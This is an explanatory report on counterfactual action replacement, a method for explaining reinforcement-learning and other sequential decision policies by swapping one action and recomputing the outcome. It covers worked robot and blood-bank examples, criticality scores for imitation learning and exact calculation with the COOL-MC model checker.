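# Counterfactual action replacement: explaining a sequential decision policy by changing one decision

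## Policies, outcomes and three kinds of "what if" question

Counterfactual action replacement is a method for explaining a sequential decision policy. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. It is sequential when it picks actions repeatedly and each action helps determine which situations come later. The method replaces the policy's action at a chosen point, leaves the rest of the policy unchanged, and compares the outcome with that of the original policy. For example, if ordering software orders 14 units of blood platelets on a Friday, action replacement estimates what would have happened if it had ordered 6.

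Much of the interest in the method comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The resulting policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it chooses a particular action. The method works just as well on a rule written on paper, provided someone can calculate or simulate what happens after a decision is changed.

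### The parts of a sequential decision

Hospitals need platelets, which keep for only about five days. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands that decides each weekday how many to order. The state describes the situation in which the policy chooses, and consists mainly of the day of the week, the order already on its way, and the stock sorted by how many days each unit has left. The action is the size of the new order, from 0 to 30 units. Demand then varies randomly around an average for that weekday. The bank issues its oldest platelets first and throws out any that have expired, and the new order arrives the next morning.

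A reward is a number that scores each step. Here the rewards are penalties of 5 for each unit of demand the bank cannot meet and 1 for each unit that expires. A policy for this problem gives an order size for every state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while other policies give a probability for each action.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem mathematically. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the chance of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The state therefore has to record the age of the stock. A total alone would leave out how many units expire tonight, so the chances for tomorrow would also depend on orders from earlier in the week.

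One passage through the process, from state to action to reward to next state and so on, is a run. A simulated run of a policy is a rollout. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Since demand is random, two rollouts from the same state under the same policy will usually differ, and statements about how good a policy is therefore concern averages. Two such averages matter here:

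- The value V(s) is the expected outcome from state s if the policy makes every choice from there on.
- The action value Q(s,a) is the expected outcome of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

The second can be written in terms of the first. If r(s,a) is the expected reward for the step and P(s′|s,a) is the chance that s′ comes next, then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

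where the sum runs over all possible next states. The formula frees one action from the policy and hands everything after it back. The outcome does not have to be a sum of rewards, either. It can be an event, such as the bank running out of platelets within 200 steps, and its expected value is then simply the probability of that event.

A simplified blood bank with only two deliveries illustrates the two quantities. Hospitals want one or two units on the first day, with equal probability, and exactly one on the second. A unit left over from the first day is still good on the second, but the bank throws out anything left after that. The penalties are Gross's, and there is no discounting. A careful policy orders two units for the first day and, for the second, only as many as it needs to have one in stock. It never runs short and wastes nothing, so its value at the start is 0. If it orders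 one unit for the first day instead, it falls one unit short half of the time, so the action value of that order is −2.5.

Suppose a careless policy also begins with two units but always orders one more for the second day, whatever is on the shelf. Half of the time a unit goes to waste, so the policy's value at the start is −0.5. The action value of the smaller first order is still −2.5. The same replacement in the same state therefore lowers the value by 2.5 under the careful policy but only by 2 under the careless one. The difference between V(s) and Q(s,a) measures the effect of an action together with the policy's later decisions.

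### Why a single choice is hard to explain

When a bank's software refuses a loan, an explanation can look for the causes in a single application. A decision in the middle of a sequence is harder to isolate, because its effects may appear days later and mix with those of other decisions. The blood bank places no orders at weekends, so its stock on Friday evening, plus Friday's order, must last until Monday's order arrives on Tuesday morning. In Gross's model, demand over those three days averages 11.5 units. If the Friday order is too small, the shortage may not appear until Monday, and the policy cannot correct it in between. If the order is too large, the surplus expires on Wednesday night, after five days of random demand and three further orders, so it is hard to tell which decision caused the waste. The surplus may also do no further damage, or a good deal, depending on whether the policy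 orders less on Monday and Tuesday.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same problem with a small grid world. An agent (the program that acts on the policy) has to pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, which carries a small risk of a large penalty. The agent may move right because it picked up the blue key some moves ago, because the blue lock lies in that direction, or because it puts speed ahead of safety and accepts the risk of the ice. In an MDP the state has to record which key the agent holds, so it includes that result of the agent's past moves. But the lock is still several moves ahead, and the state doesn't record how the agent trades safety for speed.

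Sometimes a single action is also too small a unit to explain. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that a passenger in a self-driving car is unlikely to ask about a slight turn of the steering wheel, but may well ask about the route. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, describe a music recommender that plays the same song for 10 per cent of all requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so only its frequency needs explaining, and studying one request would not reveal it.

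### Three things that share a name

The phrase "counterfactual explanation" promises help with such cases, but researchers use it for quite different operations on a policy.

Some "what if" questions are about what would follow from a different action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) study a policy that drives a car on a simulated highway. They force the car to take an action other than the one the policy would choose, then let the policy drive for a set number of steps. They show the result side by side with what follows from the policy's own choice. Gross does something similar with order sizes and calls it "counterfactual action replacement". For the blood bank, one such question is how likely a shortage would have been if the policy had ordered 6 units instead of 14.

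In older research on classifiers, the phrase refers to a change in the input. For example, a rejected loan applicant learns what would have had to be different about the application for it to be approved. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied this idea to policies that play Atari video games. Their counterfactual state is a minimally altered version of the present state in which the policy would choose a different action. In one example from Space Invaders, where the player shoots at approaching enemies, the policy's action is "move left and shoot", but removing a single enemy changes it to "move right". A viewer can learn from this that the enemy affected the choice, but not whether moving left was a good decision. Olson and colleagues leave the long-term effects of following a policy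 to later work.

A changed state must also be one that could occur. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that two states may look alike even though it takes many actions to get from one to the other, and that some changes, such as moving the goal, may break the rules of the environment. Action replacement is less prone to this problem because it starts from an unchanged state and lets the environment's rules determine what follows.

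A third use of the phrase involves the whole policy. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, present a method named COUNTERPOL, which starts from a target for the expected return and looks for the smallest change to the policy that reaches it. The target may be better or worse than the present result. If π₀ is the original policy, J(π) the expected return of a candidate policy π, and R the target, the method searches for the π that minimises

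|J(π) − R| + k · D(π₀‖π).

The first term is the distance from the target. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the candidate's action probabilities differ from the original ones, and the constant k sets the weight of this term. For the blood bank, the question would be how little the ordering policy as a whole could change and still halve its expected penalties.

In practice, the second term kept the search so close to the original policy that it was hard to reach the target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore measure the divergence from the latest version of the policy, instead of the original, after a fixed number of updates. This makes the target easier to reach, but the final change is minimal only in a weaker sense, since many small steps can add up to a large change. The result is also another neural network, and someone still has to find the states where it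 acts differently from the original.

The three operations differ in what they fix and what they find. COUNTERPOL fixes the result and searches for a change that would produce it. To find a counterfactual state, one fixes a new action and searches for a situation in which the policy would choose it. In action replacement, the person asking specifies the change and the answer is the outcome, so no such search is needed. The rest of this report is about action replacement.

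The literature does not use separate names for the three kinds of question. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) uses "counterfactual explanation" for a similar state in which the agent would act differently. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes much of the earlier work on MDPs and reinforcement learning as being about minimally altered policies, while *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses changed game images and changed actions side by side. Some of the work on changed actions, such as *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), considers what would have happened in one observed run rather than what would happen on average.

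### Where action replacement belongs among explanations

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and how. They may explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or the choice of a single action. For single actions, Saulières finds two main approaches. Feature importance, with 54 works, scores how much each part of the state affects the choice. This group includes five works on counterfactual states, which also identify the parts of the state that the choice depends on. Expected outcomes, with 31 works, explains an action by what it is likely to bring about, such as a later state, a reward, or a sequence of states and actions. Action replacement falls under expected outcomes, where Saulières lists the paired highway futures of Amitai and colleagues.

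Answering one of these questions may leave another unanswered. A feature-importance score might show that the Friday order depends heavily on how many fresh units are in stock, but not whether the size of the order affects shortages. Replacing the order would test that effect, at least within the model, without showing what information led to the order. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly answer why the policy chose as it did, though viewers can infer something about its preferences from the outcome it passed up.

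Action replacement does not fit entirely within one of the survey's categories, however. Saulières groups six works separately under "counterfactual sequences", which compare a run with another in which one or more actions depart from the policy. The survey separates these from explanations of a single action because they explain a sequence, although the operation is much the same. Gross's version goes further and replaces one order size with another in every state where the policy picks the first, so the result describes a general feature of the policy more than any one Friday's decision.

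## Defining the change: where, how often and against which alternative

Suppose a policy takes a reference action a′ in state s in place of its own choice. The local effect of this replacement is the value of the state minus the action value of a′:

V(s) − Q(s,a′).

A positive effect means the original policy has the higher expected outcome. This supports the policy's choice if the outcome is a success or a sum of rewards, and counts against it if the outcome is the probability of a shortage.

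The advantage of a′, a standard notion in reinforcement learning, is the same quantity with its sign reversed: A(s,a′) = Q(s,a′) − V(s). It measures how much better a′ is than what the policy does in s on average. The average matters when the policy is stochastic. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose an action that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Its value is 0.7, so forcing the better action has a local effect of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, meaning the replacement improves the policy. If the policy is deterministic, its own action always has an advantage of zero.

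The local effect ignores how likely the policy is to reach s in the first place. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, measure the effect from the start of the run instead. If the policy takes action a in state s at step t, they define

C(s,a) = V(s₀; a at step t) − E[V(s₀; a′ at step t)].

Here V(s₀; a at step t) is the expected outcome from the starting state s₀ when the policy takes a at step t and otherwise acts as usual. E is the average over reference actions a′ picked at random. If a is the policy's own action, the first term is simply V(s₀). Runs that are somewhere other than s at step t have the same outcome with and without a replacement in s, so they cancel out. What remains is

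C(s,a) = γᵗ · P(sₜ = s) · (V(s) − E[Q(s,a′)]).

This is the average local effect, multiplied by the chance of being in s at that moment and discounted for the delay.

### A robot on an icy floor

A robot delivering a parcel can take a short route or a long one from its starting point A. The short route leads to an icy patch B with probability 0.2 and to dry floor D with probability 0.8. The long route always leads to a corridor C. Wherever it arrives, it then drives either slowly or fast. On the ice it succeeds with probability 0.9 if it drives slowly and 0.5 if it drives fast. On the dry floor these probabilities are 1.0 and 0.95, and in the corridor it succeeds with probability 0.97 at either speed.

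The policy takes the short route and drives slowly, so its value at the start is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.98. Three replacements are worth comparing:

| Replacement | Local effect | Chance of getting there | Effect from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" at B (ice) | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| "Fast" at D (dry floor) | 1.0 − 0.95 = 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| "Long" at A (start) | 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

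The local effect of driving slowly is eight times as large on the ice as on the dry floor. The effect from the start is only twice as large, because the robot reaches the dry floor four times as often as the ice. If the short route led to ice only one time in ten, the order would reverse, with an effect from the start of 0.04 at B and 0.045 at D. Someone watching the robot as it reaches the ice needs the local effect, while someone deciding which part of the policy to check most carefully before using it a thousand times will want the effect from the start.

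A wider replacement is to drive fast wherever the policy drives slowly. The success rate then falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86, a loss of 0.12. This loss equals the sum of the effects at B and D because no run passes through both.

### Once, every time or for good

Q(s,a′) describes a single departure from the policy. If the run returns to s, the policy chooses the action there as usual. One can also replace the action at every visit to s, or everywhere the policy chooses that action, as Gross does with order sizes in a verified model.

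Replacing an action once can have a very different effect from replacing it every time. Suppose a robot has three time steps to get through a closed door, and each push opens the door with probability 0.5. A policy that always pushes fails only if all three pushes fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If the robot waits once, it has only two pushes and succeeds with probability 0.75. If it waits every time it finds the door closed, it never gets through. Waiting instead of pushing therefore lowers the probability of success by 0.125 if the robot does it once and by 0.875 if it does it every time.

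Strictly speaking, the state in this example must include the number of steps left, because the chance of success depends on it. "Closed with three steps left" and "closed with two steps left" are then different states, and no run visits either of them twice, so a robot that waits at every visit to one of them waits at most once. Keeping the robot waiting throughout requires changing the action in all three closed-door states. How much a replacement "in one state" covers therefore depends on how finely the model divides situations into states.

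Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, made the number of replacements part of the definition. They measured the expected loss of reward when an agent takes n random actions in a row and then returns to its policy. In the shooting game Beamrider, one random action usually had very little effect, while 16 usually hurt the agent's performance. But more replacements did not always do more harm. For one Pong agent, the estimated 95th percentile of the loss was almost always higher for 16 random actions than for 32. This agent sometimes kept playing badly for a while after the random actions ended and lost a second point, which in some cases was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

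The change can also be permanent. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, starts a run under the original policy and, when it first reaches a chosen state s*, switches to a baseline policy for good. Lee splits the value at the start into the rewards up to that first arrival and the rewards after it. The earlier part is the same whether or not the agent switches, so the difference comes entirely from the later part. Lee calls this difference the impact of s*. If τ is the step at which the run first reaches s*, it comes to

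E[γ^τ] · (V(s*) under the original policy − V(s*) under the baseline),

where runs that never reach s* count as zero. At the door, switching permanently to waiting has an impact of 0.875 at the first step, 0.375 at the second and 0.125 at the third, since the robot may be through the door before the switch comes. A single wait costs 0.125 from the start at any of the three steps.

Lee tried the measure on a four-by-three grid with a goal worth +1, a lava square worth −1 and a penalty of 0.04 for each move. A move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and sideways otherwise. The original policy was the optimal one, and the baseline took the shortest path to the goal. Comparing action values for a single step ranked the square beside the lava highest, whereas the impact was greatest, at 0.029, in the square next to the start. In blackjack, the baseline was the dealer's rule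 of drawing cards until the total is at least 17. The impact there was greatest for a player holding 16, when the rule still requires another card.

Lee objects that the single-step comparison may select a state the agent hardly ever reaches. The impact avoids this, but it also changes the question, because the baseline policy makes every decision after the switch. A large impact at s* may therefore come from a bad move that the baseline makes ten steps later rather than from the decision in s*. The calculation also requires a finite set of states, although Lee suggests ways of extending it.

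### How single effects add up to a changed policy

The sum of the effects at B and D gave the right answer for the robot on the ice. At the door the same method fails: each single wait costs 0.125, three of them make 0.375, and the true loss from always waiting is 0.875. An identity now known as the performance difference lemma accounts for the gap. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of it for discounted rewards. If π is the original policy and π′ the changed one, then

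V(s₀) under π′ − V(s₀) under π = Σ γᵗ E[A(sₜ,aₜ)],

where the sum runs over all steps t. The states and actions come from runs of the changed policy, but the advantages A belong to the original. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, so their formula looks slightly different.

The proof takes only a few lines, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets out in ordinary values. On average, the advantage at step t equals

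rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

with V under the original policy. Multiply this by γᵗ and add up the steps. The term γV(sₜ₊₁) from each step cancels the −V(sₜ₊₁) from the next. All that survives is the discounted sum of rewards, which is the value of the changed policy, minus V(s₀) under the original.

At the door, V is 0.875 with three steps left, 0.75 with two and 0.5 with one. Waiting uses up a step and leaves the door closed, so its advantages are −0.125, −0.25 and −0.5. A robot that always waits passes through all three closed-door states with certainty, so its advantages sum to −0.875, the correct change in value. A robot that pushes reaches the second state half of the time and the third a quarter of the time. Weighting the advantages by those chances gives −0.125 for each state and −0.375 in total. This total is wrong for the robot that always waits because it counts visits under the original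 policy, and waiting makes the later visits more likely.

The mistake hardly matters if the change is small enough. Kakade and Langford show that when a policy departs from the original with a small probability α at each step, the change in value is roughly α times the sum computed from visits under the original policy. For example, a robot that waits on a tenth of its steps at the closed door succeeds with probability 1 − 0.55³, or about 0.834. It loses 0.041, close to a tenth of the sum, which is 0.375. The approximation gets steadily worse as α grows towards 1.

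A change can also make later visits less likely. Suppose the delivery robot takes the long route and also drives fast everywhere. The separate effects of its three changes, measured from the start, add up to a loss of 0.13, but the real loss is only 0.01 because the robot never reaches the ice or the dry floor. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which traces the identity back to Howard in 1960, gives a version for runs of fixed length that counts visits under the original policy but must take action values from the changed policy. For a robot that is going to drive fast, the long route improves the value by 0.97 − 0.86 = 0.11. Subtracting 0.08 for the ice and 0.04 for the dry floor again gives −0.01.

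When the replacement affects a single state s, the identity simplifies. The effect of replacing the action at every visit, measured from the start of the run, is the local effect multiplied by the expected number of visits to s under the changed policy, with later visits discounted. A small local effect can therefore become a large one if the replacement keeps sending the run back to s.

### Which action to put in its place

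Suppose a robot at a junction can take the left corridor, the right corridor or a staircase, and its chances of success are 0.9, 0.88 and 0.1. The policy goes left. How much this decision matters depends on the alternative:

| Reference action | Success after replacement | Local effect |
|---|---|---|
| Second best (right corridor) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Worst (staircase) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Random among all three | 0.627 | 0.273 |
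| Random among the other two | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The effect against the second-best action, the right corridor, is what the policy would lose if the left corridor were closed. It is tiny here, although a wrong decision at this junction could ruin the delivery. The effect against the worst action, the staircase, shows that danger, but taking the staircase may be a mistake no sensible policy would make. Using a random action gives a figure in between, which matches neither alternative. That figure also depends on whether the policy's own action can be drawn, as it can in the definition used by Grushin and colleagues. With only two actions to choose from, half of these replacements change nothing.

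A default action, such as standing still or placing the usual order, is useful when people might really do it instead. At the junction, a default of "keep right" gives an effect of 0.02, and a default of "go straight on" gives 0.8 if the stairs are straight ahead. If the default is the policy's own action, the effect is zero, however much the decision matters. The choice of default therefore needs justifying, and comparing effects between states makes sense only if the default means much the same in each. Experiments that rank a policy's decisions use both random and default actions.

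Replacing the policy's action with the worst one requires knowing which action is worst. Grushin and colleagues decided against this because the action a policy rates lowest may not be bad, in which case the measured effect is too small. They also rejected using the variance of the outcome under random actions. In their example, there are 21 possible actions. If the policy's action earns 100 and all the others earn −100, switching to another action lowers the reward by 200, and the variance is about 1,814. If the rewards are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, a random action lowers the reward by only 100 on average, but the variance is about 3,667. Variance would therefore wrongly rank the second decision as more important than the first.

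All these comparisons use the policy's present performance as the baseline, so the effect can be low just when the agent is doing badly. If an agent in Beamrider is already steering towards its own destruction, a random action can hardly make the outcome worse. Grushin and colleagues considered comparing the random actions with an optimal policy instead, which would make the measure independent of the agent's own mistakes. However, this would require first finding an optimal policy, or something close to it.

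The reference action must also be possible in the situation. *CIPO* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, handles this with explicit rules. Its agents can call a single tool or a "skill", a ready-made sequence of tools. The method searches a run from the start for the first action with a feasible alternative of the other kind. It keeps everything before that action, makes the replacement once and lets the same policy complete the run. It replaces a skill with the first tool in the sequence, and a single tool with a skill that contains it, converting the original call's settings to fit the new one. If no suitable skill exists, it leaves the action unchanged. These rules keep the comparison realistic, but they limit the measured effect to the choice between a single tool and a sequence.

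### The worst small mistake

For a robot arm, an action is a list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. "Second best" means little here, because there are always actions nearly identical to the best one that do almost as well. A random action may be a large movement that the policy would never make. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the most harmful action within a small distance of the policy's chosen action.

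They work on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The usual method, behaviour cloning, gives every recorded state the same weight, though a slight error may be harmless while the arm reaches across a table and fatal as it closes on an object. Their measure, SCRIM (short for State CRIticality Measure), scores each recorded state by the damage that a small error could do there. If a* is the expert's action, u an error and ε the largest error allowed in any coordinate, the ideal score is

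C(s) = max [Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a* + u)] over all errors u no larger than ε.

Q is the action value under the learned policy. The score is the replacement effect of switching from the expert's action to the worst nearby action. It would equal the largest local effect within that distance if the learned policy copied the expert perfectly.

The performance difference identity explains why Ciftci and colleagues score the expert's states. If the expert is the changed policy and the imitator is the original, the performance gap between them is the sum of the imitator's advantages for the expert's actions in the states the expert visits. The recordings contain just those states. If action values vary smoothly and the expert's action is the best of the nearby actions, a copying error of size e in state s lowers the action value by at most about C(s) · (e/ε)². Errors in high-scoring states are therefore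 the most worth removing.

Ciftci and colleagues estimate the score because nobody can try every possible error. They freeze the learned policy and use reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second network that adds small disturbances to make the task fail. A critic trained alongside it predicts how each action will turn out. The score for a recorded state is the difference between the critic's predictions for the expert's action with and without the adversary's disturbance. As they acknowledge, the critic learns from runs in which the adversary never stops. Its predictions therefore include the effects of later disturbances, so the score only approximates the effect of an isolated mistake.

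In a simulated task where an arm picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, just before contact. A poor grip at that point makes the hammer fall. One rival measure, the gap between the best action value and the average over all actions, missed the alignment and peaked later, during contact. This gap amounts to the effect of replacing the best action with a random one. Ciftci and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between being sensitive to any action at all and being vulnerable to small errors. The rival measure also requires accurate values for actions far from any the policy takes.

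To test the scores directly, they let the adversary act on only a small share of steps and compared high-scoring moments with random ones. In cube stacking, disturbing 5 per cent of steps lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points at high-scoring moments and by 6 at random ones. The drops were 13 and 4 points for turning a tap, also with 5 per cent of steps disturbed, and 20 and 1 for hammering, with 10 per cent. For inserting a peg they were 13 and 6, but with 30 per cent of steps disturbed.

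Random errors within the same limits at the same high-scoring moments barely changed the success rate. A high score therefore means that some small error at that moment would be harmful, not that most would be. How often errors occur also matters. When Ciftci and colleagues added random errors at every step of cube stacking, within the limit they used for that task, success fell from 72 to 24 per cent.

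Ciftci and colleagues also used the scores to train new policies, giving more weight to high-scoring states. Average success over the four simulated tasks rose from 48.5 to 61.5 per cent. Cube stacking rose from 68 to 91 per cent and hammering from 61 to 83, while peg insertion slipped from 26 to 25. Weighting states instead by the gap between the best and average action values gave an average of only 46 per cent. Training on a quarter of the recorded states, selected with the help of SCRIM, gave 54 per cent success on average, compared with 47 for a random quarter and 48.5 for the full set. Peg insertion was again the exception, falling from 26 per cent with the full set to 13 with the selected quarter. Ciftci and colleagues suggest that extra weight helps only where a policy makes its larger errors in critical states, which was not the case for peg insertion.

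On a real robot arm, the weighting raised the success rate from 56 to 76 per cent for stacking cubes and from 56 to 88 per cent for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the gain in stacking is five more successes and could be partly luck. These training results show that the scores are useful, but the disturbance tests give more direct evidence that the scores identify the moments when a mistake does most harm.

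The adversary also needs enough training. Halfway through training, it was already as effective as the final version at hammering, but on the other three tasks it lowered success by at most 5 points at the moments it scored highest. That was no more than the fully trained adversary lowered success at random moments.

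## Calculating the effect exactly with a model checker

Someone who knows every state, action and transition probability of an MDP can use a model checker to calculate the effect of a replacement instead of estimating it. A model checker is a program that takes a formal description of a system and a precisely stated property, and calculates whether the property holds or, if chance is involved, how likely it is to hold. COOL-MC, which Gross and three colleagues presented in 2022, connects policies from reinforcement learning to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

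### From a policy to a probability

The user first describes the MDP in the PRISM language, using variables and commands. Each command has a guard, which is the condition for using it, and a list of possible results with their probabilities. In Gross's platelet model, each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the day's demand. The guard on an order of k units requires the stock plus k to be at most 30.

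COOL-MC then starts at the initial state and queries the policy for its action. It adds every state that can follow that action, with its probability, then queries the policy in each of those states, and continues until it finds no new states. It leaves out states reachable only through actions the policy doesn't choose, and it doesn't explore beyond states where the outcome is already decided. The result is the induced Markov chain, in which the policy fixes every action and only the transitions are random. If π(s) is the policy's action in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′|s,π(s)). COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture.

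The chain can be far smaller than the MDP. The full platelet model has 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions. Under the policy that Gross trained, the chain for calculating the risk of a stockout has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions.

The user also has to state the outcome in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a process unfolds over time. COOL-MC uses probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In this notation, the query

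P=?(◊≤200 empty)

asks how likely the stock is to reach zero within 200 steps, or 100 days. The diamond stands for "eventually". Another operator, "until", sets a condition on what happens along the way. Gross uses it to ask how likely the stock is to stay at five units or more until the day it reaches zero. The answers are 0.029 for the first query and 0.015 for the second, so about half of these stockouts come without a period of low stock as a warning.

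One way to calculate such a probability is to work backwards from the event. Let pₙ(s) be the probability of reaching a target state within n steps of s. In a target state it is always 1. In any other state p₀(s) is 0, and for larger n

pₙ(s) = Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) pₙ₋₁(s′).

For the robot at the closed door, this gives the earlier figures of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 for one, two and three steps. If the query has no time limit, the probability p satisfies p = 0.5 + 0.5p, so p is 1 and the robot always gets through eventually. Waiting once then has no effect, but with a limit of three steps it lowers the probability by 0.125. The effect therefore has to be defined for a specific query, including any time limit.

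To replace an action, COOL-MC substitutes the reference action wherever the policy picks the original one, rebuilds the chain from the initial state and repeats the query. It has to rebuild the chain because the new action may lead to states that the original policy never reaches. The same procedure works for removing an input from the network instead of replacing an action.

### Language models as advisers and as policies

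In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) used an earlier form of the method to repair policies. They trained a policy for a cleaning robot, built its induced chain, and picked out the states where the policy's action could lead directly to a violation, such as an empty battery. For each state, they gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task, the state and the action, and asked what had gone wrong. The output contained an explanation of the mistake and an alternative action. They then made the policy take that action in that state, rebuilt the chain and checked it again.

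These changes lowered the probability of running out of energy from 0.603 to 0.406. Using the policy's own second choice instead raised it to 0.660. For three rarer errors, including leaving a dirty room, the second choice did as well as the language model's suggestion. The suggestions also depended on how Gross and Spieker described the task. A description written specifically for the energy problem lowered the probability of running out of energy to 0.265. When they supplied PRISM code instead of an English description, the probability of idling at the wrong moment rose from 0.023 to 0.050, so a plausible alternative still needs checking. The method also changes only the last action before a violation, which may be too late if the battery has been running down for many steps.

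Language models have since become much better at such tasks. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the PRISM code, the property and a short description for each of three small tasks. The models wrote all the weights of a policy network themselves. In all 18 runs, the network achieved the best possible probability before the language model received any feedback from Storm.

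A language model can also be the policy. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) extended COOL-MC with an encoder that turns each state into a prompt and a parser that turns the reply into an action. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, so the user could replace a language model's action and recompute the outcome.

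One task was Frozen Lake, a slippery four-by-four grid with holes, where a policy trained by reinforcement learning fell into the water with probability 0.18. Four of the five small open language models tested fell in with probability 0.96 or more. The fifth, a version of Mistral, never fell in, but its chain had only four states. Crossing from start to goal takes at least seven, so this policy was safe only because it never reached the goal. A policy can therefore have zero probability of a bad event and still be useless, so it helps to check the probability of success as well.

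Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat the writing of a text as the Markov chain. Each state is the text so far, and each transition adds a token (a word or part of one) with the probability that the language model gives it. Because there are too many possible texts to follow, they follow only the most likely tokens and send all the others to a single end state. The result is exact for the texts they follow, but the outcomes of the others remain unknown.

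### Smaller platelet orders

In March 2026, Gross published two case studies that replace an action throughout a trained policy. One is about ordering platelets and the other is about maintaining three bridges.

| Replacement | Outcome | Original policy | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 6 units instead of 14 | Stock reaches zero within 200 steps | 0.029 | 0.0287 |
| Order 6 units instead of 14 | Stock reaches its limit of 30 within 200 steps | 0.0105 | 0.0103 |
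| Major bridge repair instead of minor | Maintenance budget reaches zero | 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.20 × 10⁻⁵ |

The platelet policy orders 14 units in 11.8 per cent of its reachable states, yet cutting these orders by more than half had almost no effect. The stockout risk may not have fallen at all, since the original figure was rounded to 0.029 and could be anything from 0.0285 to 0.0295. Gross infers that the policy places these orders when there is already enough stock for a smaller order to suffice. This is possible, but the guard allows an order of 14 only when stock is at most 16 units, which is two or three weekdays' demand.

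These numbers are also consistent with other explanations. The 11.8 per cent is a share of the states in the chain and does not measure how often the policy visits them. Gross also calculates the average number of steps before each order size first occurs. An order of 19 units is reachable, but takes about 400 million steps on average to appear.

The share of states in which a network chooses an optimal action can be a very misleading measure of its performance, as Gross's later experiments with network weights show. In a task where a taxi has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39 per cent of states, but both still finished the jobs with probability 1 because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result. In another experiment, the taxi also had to keep a reserve of fuel whenever it carried a passenger. Corrections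 to the network raised the share of states with an optimal action from 37.9 to 98.4 per cent, but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. The few remaining errors, or even one of them, were enough to make every run fail.

The replacement does not affect runs without a 14-unit order, so the stockout risk can change by at most the probability that the policy places such an order within the 200 steps. One more query would give that probability. Most order sizes appear fairly soon, so 14-unit orders as a whole are probably not that rare. Those placed when stock is low may be rare, however, and cutting them would do the most harm. The policy may also make up for a smaller order by ordering more on the following days.

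The definition of a stockout also affects the result. In Gross's model, the label "empty" describes the stock at the end of a demand step, after that day's order has been added. Even if hospitals ask for more than the bank has, an order of any size keeps the stock above zero at the end of the step. Only a day without an order, such as a Saturday or Sunday, can end with zero stock. The query therefore does not count a Monday shortage caused by a small Friday order if the bank orders even one unit that Monday.

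The label "full" is similarly narrow. The stock can reach 30 only if the order brings it to exactly 30 and no units go to hospitals or expire that day. An order of 14 can do this only when there are exactly 16 units in stock. Gross treats a full inventory as a sign of potential waste, but a bank could throw away platelets every week without ever being full. The training penalties count unmet demand and expired units, so the change in expected penalty would be a better test of the smaller orders.

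Even a correct zero effect would not show that the 14-unit orders were good. Storm computed from the full MDP that the best possible policy has a stockout risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so almost all of the trained policy's 2.9 per cent risk is avoidable. Suppose the policy later skips an order at a bad moment, and the stock runs out whether it ordered 14 units or 6 the week before. The replacement then has no effect, as it would if the bank had plenty in stock, so a zero effect cannot distinguish a poor order from a needless one.

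### Changing one state at a time

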